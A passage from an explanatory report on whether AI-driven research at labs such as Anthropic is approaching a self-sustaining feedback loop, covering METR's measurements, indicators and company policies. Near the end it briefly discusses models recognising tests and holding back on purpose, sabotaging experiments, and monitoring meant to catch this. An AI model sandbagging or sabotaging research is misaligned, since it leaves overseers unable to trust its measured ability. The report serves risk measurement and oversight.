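Cunningham's group think the gain per point is probably increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would hide such an increase. Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four. The average gain per point would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, and R would have risen from about 0.4 to 1.1.

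Informal polls at Anthropic hint that the feedback is getting stronger. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. A doubling of research effort would put the loop above the threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

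### Naam's weaker loop

The futurist and novelist Naam, also writing in September 2026, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to an R between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham's formula gives values in that range if the uplift is 1.4-fold, or if it is fourfold and labour makes up only a third of research effort. Uncertainty about how much AI helps researchers, and how much researchers matter compared with chips, could therefore account for the gap between 0.6 and Naam's range.

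Naam's doubts rest partly on data that OpenAI published about its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, and failing any of them ruined it, the models would finish about 22% of projects without help. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were roughly 15 minutes long, and that length was no greater in July than over the whole period.

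Naam estimates from ECI benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol has an 80% time horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's research. He concedes that the tasks differ. METR's are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real projects often depend on unwritten context. The flat trend is also hard to interpret. If staff give better models harder work, the models could improve all year without their success rate rising.

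### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had access to much better data about one company. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use for the analysis. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could examine. It includes:

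- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of algorithmic efficiency and training computing
- headcount, and which staff contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents
- internal documents on research that AI did autonomously
- about 15 interviews with staff

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

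METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic would have been progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution, instead of twice its old pace. METR is much less sure about the 80% figure than about the acceleration itself, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

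METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

METR also describes ways in which it could be wrong about the acceleration:

- The AECI covers tasks that a computer can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.
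- Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, as Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain. That would make recent progress look faster by comparison.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.
- If AI takes over more of the research, the estimate could soon be too low.

Results on well-specified tasks can mislead. According to an earlier finding in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected about half of the agent-written code that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. A model could therefore improve quickly on the tests without becoming equally useful to a researcher.

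Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

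### Does this contradict Anthropic's system cards?

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on capabilities and risks, with each major model. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That is less than the sustained doubling that its policy treats as a threshold. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times.

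These figures are consistent with METR's measurement. Anthropic's 1.5 was a minimum, and both 1.5 and 1.7 fall within METR's confidence interval. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Whether the acceleration crosses the threshold also depends on how one reads the policy. By METR's estimates, AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7, which puts Anthropic just below the threshold if AI has to double the pace by itself. Cotra reads the policy as requiring only that the pace has doubled and that AI is plausibly the reason. On that reading, Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

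METR and Anthropic did disagree about an earlier date, 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

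### What a doubled pace implies about R

A pile below the critical point multiplies a steady neutron source by 1/(1 − k). Jones's equation gives a similar result for a laboratory whose numbers of people and chips grow at a steady rate. If R is constant and below 1, capability eventually grows 1/(1 − R) times as fast as it would without feedback. An R of 0.5 doubles the pace, and Cunningham's 0.56 would raise it about 2.3-fold. With Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2, the pace would rise by only 11% to 25%. METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with such weak feedback, unless most of the speed-up has some other cause or the AECI overstates it.

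However, it takes time for the pace to settle. Take the growth rates from Cunningham's calibration, let training computing grow 4.5-fold a year, set λ and β to 0.6, and suppose that feedback begins at a definite date:

| R | Pace after 1 year (old pace = 1) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |

We can't tell from METR's finding which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. A laboratory running at 1.9 times its old pace might be near its limit or on the way to five times, if R is below 1. If R were above 1, its pace would also pass 1.9, but it would never level off. Knowing when feedback began would help, but AI assistance came in gradually and other causes contributed to the first part of the speed-up.

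METR's result also implies that research sped up by much more than a factor of two. If the computing used for training grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, better algorithms accounted for about 42% of earlier progress. For the rate of total progress to double without faster growth in computing, algorithmic progress would have to become about 3.4 times as fast. Such a large change in one year suggests either that AI is helping a great deal or that the index overstates the improvement, perhaps because laboratories now concentrate on the kinds of task it contains.

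### Eight times the code

Company figures on output have risen much more than any estimate of progress. Anthropic reported that, besides Claude's 80% share of its merged code, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagree.

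Suppose that coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, and that every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even instant coding could then at most double the number of projects, since researchers would spend all their time on the other work. Twice as many projects would need only twice as much code, so an eightfold increase in code would fit this case only if much of the code were unnecessary.

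Researchers may instead be able to replace some of the other work with code, for example by running ten quick simulations rather than thinking hard about which one to run. If they can replace enough of it that coding still takes half their time (σ = 1), their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

A reader of Kwa's post objected that easier coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Much of the extra code would then be written for failed ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before, and it would add little to progress.

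Even if Kwa is right about researchers, the effect shrinks at each further step. With assumptions used earlier for the weight of labour and for duplicated work, the eightfold increase becomes:

| Quantity | Assumption | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Anthropic's figure | 8 times |
| Researchers' output | Coding was half the work, σ = 1 | 2.8 times |
| Research effort | Labour has a weight of one third, computing has the rest | 1.4 times |
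| Pace of algorithmic progress | λ = 0.6 | 1.2 times |
| Pace of capability growth | Algorithms account for 42% of progress | 1.1 times |

If researchers' output had instead risen twelvefold, as Anthropic's staff claimed in October, capability would grow only about 1.3 times as fast. METR's estimate is well above that. If it is correct, computing power limits research less than the table assumes, or AI also helps researchers use their chips better, for instance by choosing better experiments.

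### Why surveys and trials disagree

The staff figures also have problems. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. The two can differ greatly, since AI may let someone build ten charts in the time one used to take, when only two are worth having. METR considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. According to Cunningham and colleagues, workers in this survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figures from Anthropic.

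Controlled trials don't rely on self-reports, but they have become hard to run. METR began a new one in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and later concluded that the results were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore missed the developers who depend on AI most, and probably understated how useful it is. Surveys probably err in the other direction.

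### How much research does AI lead?

Anthropic's automation index measures how research and development work is divided between Claude and people. The share that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but Naam points out that Anthropic recorded no cases of AI completing research tasks fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the index, so their errors could affect the result.

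The index has only two published values, too short a record for a reliable forecast. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most internal research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. A straight line through the two values would reach 100% in about February 2028. If instead the *odds* that Claude leads a piece of work kept multiplying at the same rate, as on an S-shaped curve, the share would already be 92% in February 2027.

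A high score also wouldn't mean that research had sped up in proportion, because the work that people still lead may delay the rest.

There is some evidence that AI is improving at the judgement that people still supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic tested its models against human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In other published tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize a piece of code, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

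OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The 15-minute horizon in OpenAI's own data is compatible with this claim, because it counts only work that the models finish without help. But a system that needs help so often is still mainly a tool for raising researchers' output, so the supply of researchers continues to limit how much of this labour the company can use.

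### Public models show a smaller change

If AI is speeding up research throughout the industry, the effect should eventually appear in released models. So far it appears smaller there than in Anthropic's internal models. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, in which case part of the apparent speed-up isn't real, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

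Thezvi, who thinks self-improvement is close, concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. He thinks this reading is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If he is right, public data lag behind the research by at least the months between finishing a model and releasing it, and the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a few models at one company, scored on that company's index.

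The choice of index also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's depends more on difficult mathematics at the upper end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. For the same reason, Anthropic's index may show acceleration in the skills that AI research uses before other skills speed up.

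The public trend had already become steeper before the period METR studied. Epoch AI linked this speed-up to reasoning models and found it clearly on three of the four measures it tested. Much of METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, falls after those models first appeared, so a doubling relative to that baseline would come on top of an earlier speed-up that had little to do with AI doing research.

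Few forecasters expected a change this large so soon. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, the median expert saw a 20% chance that growth in effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, saw an 8% chance. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

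## Which measurements would show the threshold approaching, and how much warning would they give?

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated how fast the company's models were improving, but a self-improvement loop on either side of the threshold could have produced the same pace. To tell whether R is approaching 1, an observer has to know how much each gain in capability adds to research and how quickly the research gets harder. Companies hold most of the records that would help, but they have published little of what matters most.

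### Six indicators

Burtsev lists several quantities that would help to estimate R, Ord asks for generation times, and Cunningham and colleagues add the growth of research inputs. Together, their proposals give six indicators:

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity per unit of capability | How much more a team discovers with a model one ECI point better | Companies; outsiders have surveys and a few trials | Staff may overestimate their gains, and faster coding adds less to research as a whole |
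| Share of AI-made gains that reach the next model | How much of the possible benefit survives testing, integration and training | Companies, in experiment logs and training records | A simple count treats a tiny adjustment and a major discovery alike |
| Generation time for pretraining and for reinforcement learning | The time from an improvement to its use in producing the next | Companies; outsiders see release dates | It affects the speed of growth but doesn't locate the threshold |
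| Growth in research inputs | The increase in staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers | Companies, in their accounts; outsiders can estimate staff and chips | Total headcount includes people who do no research |
| Rising difficulty | How much less the same effort yields as the field advances | Companies, if they repeat old problems with new models | Better researchers can hide the fact that problems are getting harder |
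| Transfer between laboratories | How much one laboratory's advance helps another | No single company | Every company can be below the threshold while the group is above it |

In Burtsev's model, a laboratory's own R depends on productivity per unit of capability, the surviving share and rising difficulty. Measuring how fast inputs grow helps distinguish progress caused by the self-improvement loop from progress bought with a larger budget.

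Counting proposals can give the wrong surviving share. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 changes to a training method and ten go into the next model. The share by count is 0.01. But if those ten bring 60% of the benefit that all the useful proposals could have brought, the share that matters for R is 0.6.

Ord wants laboratories to report generation times separately for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and for later reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from its successes. An average of the two could be confusing because it can fall even when neither loop has become faster. If 80% of gains pass through a nine-month pretraining loop and 20% through a two-month reinforcement learning loop, the average is 7.6 months. If the proportions reverse, it drops to 3.4 months.

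Transfer is the hardest of the six to measure. An auditor with access to several companies could ask each one which techniques in its latest model came from elsewhere, and how much they contributed. Even this would miss ideas that staff absorbed from a rival's paper without remembering the source.

### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues identify three large gaps in the data: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes directly, for example its share of technical advances. Their wish list asks companies for:

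- the computing they used to train models since 2024, including post-training
- the number of research staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately
- spending over time on experiments and on running AI for research
- total research spending, with a price index that allows for cheaper chips
- results from AI systems on real training problems, and the returns to spending on AI, people and mixed teams

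There are no public data on what share of research spending goes on running AI. This figure would be especially useful because, by a standard result in economics, an input's share of a well-divided budget equals its elasticity. A budget is well divided when the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount to research effort. If AI labour takes 20% of such a budget, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to research effort.

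To turn this into R, we also need to know how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies that Cunningham's group cite imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more AI labour. Combining this with the values they use for the rest of the formula gives:

| AI labour's share of research spending | R if a point is worth 16% more labour | R if a point is worth 35% more labour |
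|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 1.56 |

At the higher value, the loop would cross the threshold when AI labour took just over half the budget, but at the lower value it wouldn't cross even if AI labour took all of it.

AI labour's share of research spending provides a check on the current estimate of R, about 0.6, which came from staff reports of uplift. An R that high would require the share to be roughly 30% to 60%. Cunningham's group think it is probably still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments. If so, either R is well below 0.6, or companies spend much less on AI labour than it is worth to them. The second explanation is plausible while companies are still learning to use agents, so the spending share could lag behind the feedback it is meant to measure.

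A cheap way to find out whether chips or researchers are limiting progress would be for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. Answers of 10%, 20% and 80% would suggest that neither input does much without the other, so adding many AI researchers without more chips would probably help little. These answers would be opinions, but they'd come from people who regularly make decisions about staff and computing. A better but far more expensive test would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing.

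Other researchers have proposed a broader set of measurements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe 14 metrics. Eight of them bear on how far AI has taken over research or how fast it progresses:

- tests of research skill
- controlled comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams
- gains in computing efficiency
- staff surveys
- researchers' use of time
- headcount
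- the division of computing among activities
- the share of research spending that goes on computing

The other six mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments and which actions they are allowed to take without human approval. They matter for safety at any value of R but reveal little about R.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics in combination, because each can be misleading by itself. For example, they treat falling headcount as a sign of automation, but a company might hire more people because each can now direct many agents. If computing takes up a rising share of spending, the company could be running more AI researchers or larger experiments, and seeing how it divides its computing between the two would help to tell which.

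They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the laboratory closest to the threshold. If four equally large laboratories had an R of 0.4 and a fifth had 0.95, the industry average would be 0.51.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of these metrics, including measures of staff productivity. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a value at which it would limit automation.

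### Why the familiar charts are weak evidence

Benchmark scores, code shares and time horizons are easier to find than any of the six indicators. They show that AI is improving and that researchers use it, but they are poor indicators of R.

Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop to be above the threshold. Two laboratories' benchmark scores could both rise by 20 points a year for different reasons. The first has a large budget that would bring 14 points a year without feedback, and an R of 0.3. The second has a smaller budget that would bring 6 points, and an R of 0.7. The trend in scores would not distinguish them, because 14/(1 − 0.3) and 6/(1 − 0.7) both equal 20. If R rose by 0.2 in each, the first would speed up to 28 points a year and the second to 60.

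The share of code written by AI doesn't measure R, which depends on what a better model adds to research. Suppose a new model raises AI's share from 80% to 90%, but human review holds up every project. Research goes no faster, so the extra automation adds nothing to the feedback. The next model might still write 90% of the code but choose much better experiments, which could raise R considerably.

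Time horizons don't measure how fast a model works or how soon its successor will arrive. Ord therefore thinks rising horizons alone are unlikely to make generation times shrink rapidly. A model could double its horizon by making fewer mistakes, and the next training run would still take three months.

Benchmarks of research skill are more relevant. They could show that automation is getting nearer, but according to Chan and colleagues, they might not show how far away it is. Most test software engineering rather than the ability to choose research ideas, and they test agents working alone, while companies mostly use AI alongside people.

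### The lasting effect of a steady push

Operators of a nuclear pile can estimate how close it is to critical from below, by watching how much it multiplies a steady source of neutrons. Burtsev's equation for a small lead makes a similar method possible for AI research. In his model,

yearly change in the lead = −s × lead + s × R × earlier lead

where s is the speed of progress multiplied by the rate at which it gets harder, and the earlier lead is the lead one delay ago. Burtsev considers what happens to a single gain. The following step, which is not in his paper, adds a steady outside push, p. This could be a group of researchers who work without AI and supply extra improvements at a constant rate:

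yearly change in the lead = −s × lead + s × R × earlier lead + p

Below the threshold, the lead eventually settles. Its yearly change is then zero and the earlier lead equals the present one, so

lead = (p / s) × 1 / (1 − R)

Without feedback, the push would produce a lasting lead of p/s. Feedback multiplies that lead by 1/(1 − R), which is 2.5 when R is 0.6 and 10 when R is 0.9.

As with the pile, the inverse of the multiplier is easier to use because it falls to zero at the threshold. Suppose three successive generations of models multiplied the same push by 1.5, 2 and 3. The inverses would be 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33, and a straight line through them would reach zero two generations later.

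The difficulty is the wait. With s at 1 per year and a half-year delay, as in the earlier example of a lucky gain, the effect of the push grows as follows, where 1 is the level it would eventually reach without feedback:

| Time since the push began | R = 0 | R = 0.6 | R = 0.9 | R = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 3 years | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
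| 10 years | 1.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Eventually | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | No limit |

After one year, all four laboratories look much the same. After three years, the laboratory just below the threshold still differs little from the one just above it. A company could not wait for the final level, because R would be very unlikely to stay constant for ten years. It would also need, for comparison, an identical laboratory that had not received the push.

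Small automated loops are more promising. If agents repeatedly improved the training of a small model and each round took a few hours, researchers could run two copies of the loop and add a fixed number of human improvements to one of them every round. The gap between the two would level off within weeks if R was well below 1. This experiment would estimate R only for that loop, but it would also show whether the method works.

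### Withholding a new model

A company could instead measure a single pass around the loop and calculate the multiplication from that. The wish list in Cunningham and colleagues' paper includes a randomized trial of the productivity that extra capability brings. One way to run it would be to withhold a new model from some research teams:

1. When the new model is ready, the company chooses at random which teams receive it. The others keep the previous model for three months.
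2. Every team keeps the same staff and the same chips.
3. At the end, independent staff retest each team's discoveries and measure how much they improve training.
4. The company records which of these discoveries reach the next model, and how much of the benefit survives.

Suppose the new model scores four ECI points higher. With the values in Cunningham's calibration, teams using it should achieve about 45% more if R is 0.6, and about 85% more if R is 1, the threshold. But research results vary a great deal between teams. If a typical team's output differed from the average by about 50%, the company would need roughly 33 teams in each group for the trial to distinguish between these two values of R with reasonable confidence.

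The trial would reduce the company's output, because some of its researchers would have to work with a worse tool. If half the teams went without a model that raised output by 45%, total output over those months would be about 16% lower than if every team had it. A company that already introduces new models to its teams in stages could randomize the order and lose much less output.

Several things could spoil the result. Teams share code, so those without the new model would still benefit from what it discovered, and the measured difference would be too small. Staff might refuse to give up the better model, as developers did in METR's trial of AI tools. Three months may also be too short for a model's help with long projects to show.

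Even a clean trial would estimate only how research responds to a better model. The company would still need to know how strongly efficiency gains raise capability and how quickly progress gets harder. The test across generations could estimate the last of these, but only for problems small enough to repeat.

### Slow recovery as a warning

The same equation suggests a second warning sign, which is that a one-off lead fades more slowly as R rises towards the threshold of 1. With the settings above, the lead eventually halves every 2.3 years at an R of 0.6, every 4.9 years at 0.8 and every 10 years at 0.9.

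Ecologists and climate scientists call this effect "critical slowing down" and look for it in lakes, forests and ice sheets that might change abruptly. They can often detect it without disturbing the system, because as recovery slows, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely and random fluctuations tend to grow. Ecologists have found these signs in laboratory populations of yeast and cyanobacteria as conditions approached the point of collapse. They also found them in a Wisconsin lake where they had gradually added predatory fish, more than a year before its food web finished changing.

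The signs can also appear when no threshold is near. Fluctuations in the lake grow when the weather becomes more variable, and recovery can slow before a smooth change. A large enough shock can push a system across a threshold before its recovery slows. This could explain why some analyses of Greenland ice cores found no clear warning before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age.

Slower recovery would be harder to detect in AI research than in a lake. Ecologists can take thousands of readings while conditions change slowly, but a laboratory produces only a few major models a year and changes its methods between them. Larger swings in benchmark scores might come from new tests or a new training method rather than from slower recovery. For a whole company, the trial with withheld models would be a better use of effort.

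### How large is the margin of error?

Cunningham's formula multiplies three factors, so their errors combine. If each factor has a standard deviation of about 30% and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. An estimate of 0.6 then has a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 0.36 to 1.0, which means a steady push could be multiplied by anything from 1.6 to infinity.

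| Estimate of R | Range with 30% errors | Chance that R is above 1 | Range with 10% errors | Chance that R is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24–0.67 | 4% | 0.34–0.48 | Near zero |
| 0.6 | 0.36–1.0 | 16% | 0.50–0.71 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.48–1.3 | 33% | 0.67–0.95 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.54–1.5 | 42% | 0.76–1.07 | 27% |

With 30% errors, a company that wanted to be 95% sure of staying below the threshold would have to act when its estimate reached about 0.43. With 10% errors, it could wait until about 0.75. Better measurement therefore lets a company go further before stopping, which gives it a reason to pay for trials.

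Errors of 30% would be an improvement on present knowledge. Published values for just one factor, the return to research, span a wider range than that. In its note on the paper, METR calls the whole calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

A trend may be more reliable than a single estimate, because an error that is always the same proportion of the true value doesn't affect the relative change. If estimates rose from 0.3 to 0.6, R would have doubled even if both were too low by the same proportion. But such an error still affects the predicted date of the crossing. Suppose three generations of models gave estimates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A straight line through them reaches 1 four generations later. If the true values were one and a half times as large, at 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, the loop would cross the threshold before the next generation was complete.

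Estimates of R also lag by about six months, because they rely on growth rates measured over about a year. If R were rising by 0.3 a year, this lag alone would make the estimate about 0.15 too low.

### What today's R leaves open

Ord objects that local measurements can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion, by which he means growth towards infinity at a definite date. Better instruments wouldn't change this, because an explosion depends on the whole future path of growth, and faster growth at one stage can make up for slow growth at another.

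For example, two laboratories could both have an R of 1.2 today. One has plenty of good ideas left and will stay at 1.2 for years, while the other is about to exhaust its approach and will fall to 0.5. A perfect measurement would give the same result for both. A third laboratory, now at 0.8, might later pass 1 and go further than either.

Ord still counts returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and returns below it as evidence against one, but thinks this evidence is limited. He would also look at how the returns are changing, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

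His argument applies more to the eventual outcome than to the threshold. R describes the loop as it is now, so in principle a measurement can show that R has passed 1. A regulator could use that measurement to tell whether a laboratory's progress is currently sustaining itself, but not to predict how long this will last. Near the threshold, even the current state would be hard to determine, because measures of AI capability are rough and small differences in R decide whether progress sustains itself.

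### Breakthroughs

A trend gives warning only if R changes gradually. A breakthrough such as a new architecture can double R at once, as in the earlier example, and a company couldn't predict it from its past measurements.

The company's own researchers might still have some warning, because they would normally test a new design on small models before training a large one. They could repeat the measurements of R on the small models before using the large one for research, although the results might underestimate R if the design works best at scale.

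R could also jump when AI learns to do the last part of a job that still needed people, who had been slowing it down. Researchers could watch for this by measuring each part separately. If AI did nine parts of a job well and failed at the tenth, rapid improvement in the tenth would be more informative than another gain in the average score.

### When the tests themselves fail

Measuring productivity per unit of capability requires a reliable measure of capability. Tests stop providing one when they become too easy, because a better model then barely scores higher. Chan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which reached the ceiling of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

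This can cause a false alarm. Suppose a new model is four ECI points better and raises research output by 45%, but tests near their ceiling record only two of those points. The gain per point then looks twice as large as it is, and the estimate of R doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. The error comes from combining a new productivity figure with an older estimate of how strongly efficiency raises the index. If researchers measured both with the same tests and the same models, the ceiling would shrink the second figure as much as it inflated the first, and R would stay at 0.6. The calculation fails if the tests record no gain.

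Cheating has the opposite effect. If a model has seen the answers in its training data, or has found a way to pass the scoring program's checks without doing the task, its score rises more than its usefulness to researchers, so each point seems to add less to research. An observer who combined this lower estimate with an old figure for the effect of efficiency would underestimate R.

A model could also do worse on purpose. Chan and colleagues report that leading models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. They raise this as a problem for tests of misbehaviour, but it could affect tests of research skill too. If a model held back only on tests, a trial on real projects would still show its ability. If it also held back at work, the trial would correctly measure a small contribution, but that contribution could grow suddenly once the model stopped holding back.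 To guard against this, a company would have to combine estimates of R with the metrics on oversight, including tests of whether its monitoring would catch a model instructed to sabotage research.

### Warning for outsiders

Outsiders would get less warning than the companies, which use new models internally first. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider requiring regular reports on what might hold the loop back and on signs that an explosion has begun, such as AI's share of research contributions and the pace of efficiency gains. AI's share could rise long before R reached 1, while a clear change in the pace of efficiency gains might appear only after R had passed 1.

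Suppose R rises by 0.3 a year and the public learns about each model six months after the company starts using it. If public estimates also average over the previous year, they give the value of R from about a year earlier. On the day the company crossed the threshold, the latest public estimate would be about 0.7.

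## Which rules and company commitments are tied to self-improvement, and what would they catch?

AI companies wrote rules about self-improvement before anyone had measured how strong the feedback was. Some rules apply when a model reaches a certain level of capability, others when AI has taken over a certain share of the research or when progress has sped up by a certain amount. None uses R. They can still be useful, but they may take effect well before or well after a loop crosses the critical threshold.

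### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company plans to do as its models become more dangerous. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet its threshold for automated research:

1. A model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
2. Anthropic could observe or expect a doubling of the pace at which its models improve, with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of it.

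The first route depends on the degree of automation and the second on a speed-up. For the second, Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The same trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This last condition comes closest to a test of R, but a laboratory below the critical threshold could meet it, like the one in the earlier example with an R of 0.8.

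The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act before a speed-up appears in its test results, which describe research it has already done. Anthropic used this option on 10 November 2026, when it stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

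For this stage, Anthropic aims to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic safety tests of its models, and risk reports that outsiders review. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that security is especially important here because research agents have insider access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence later generations of AI.

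None of these steps requires Anthropic to slow down. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment and separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Meeting the threshold should therefore lead to closer monitoring of the feedback loop, but won't necessarily weaken the loop.

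### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security in place. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model developed in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

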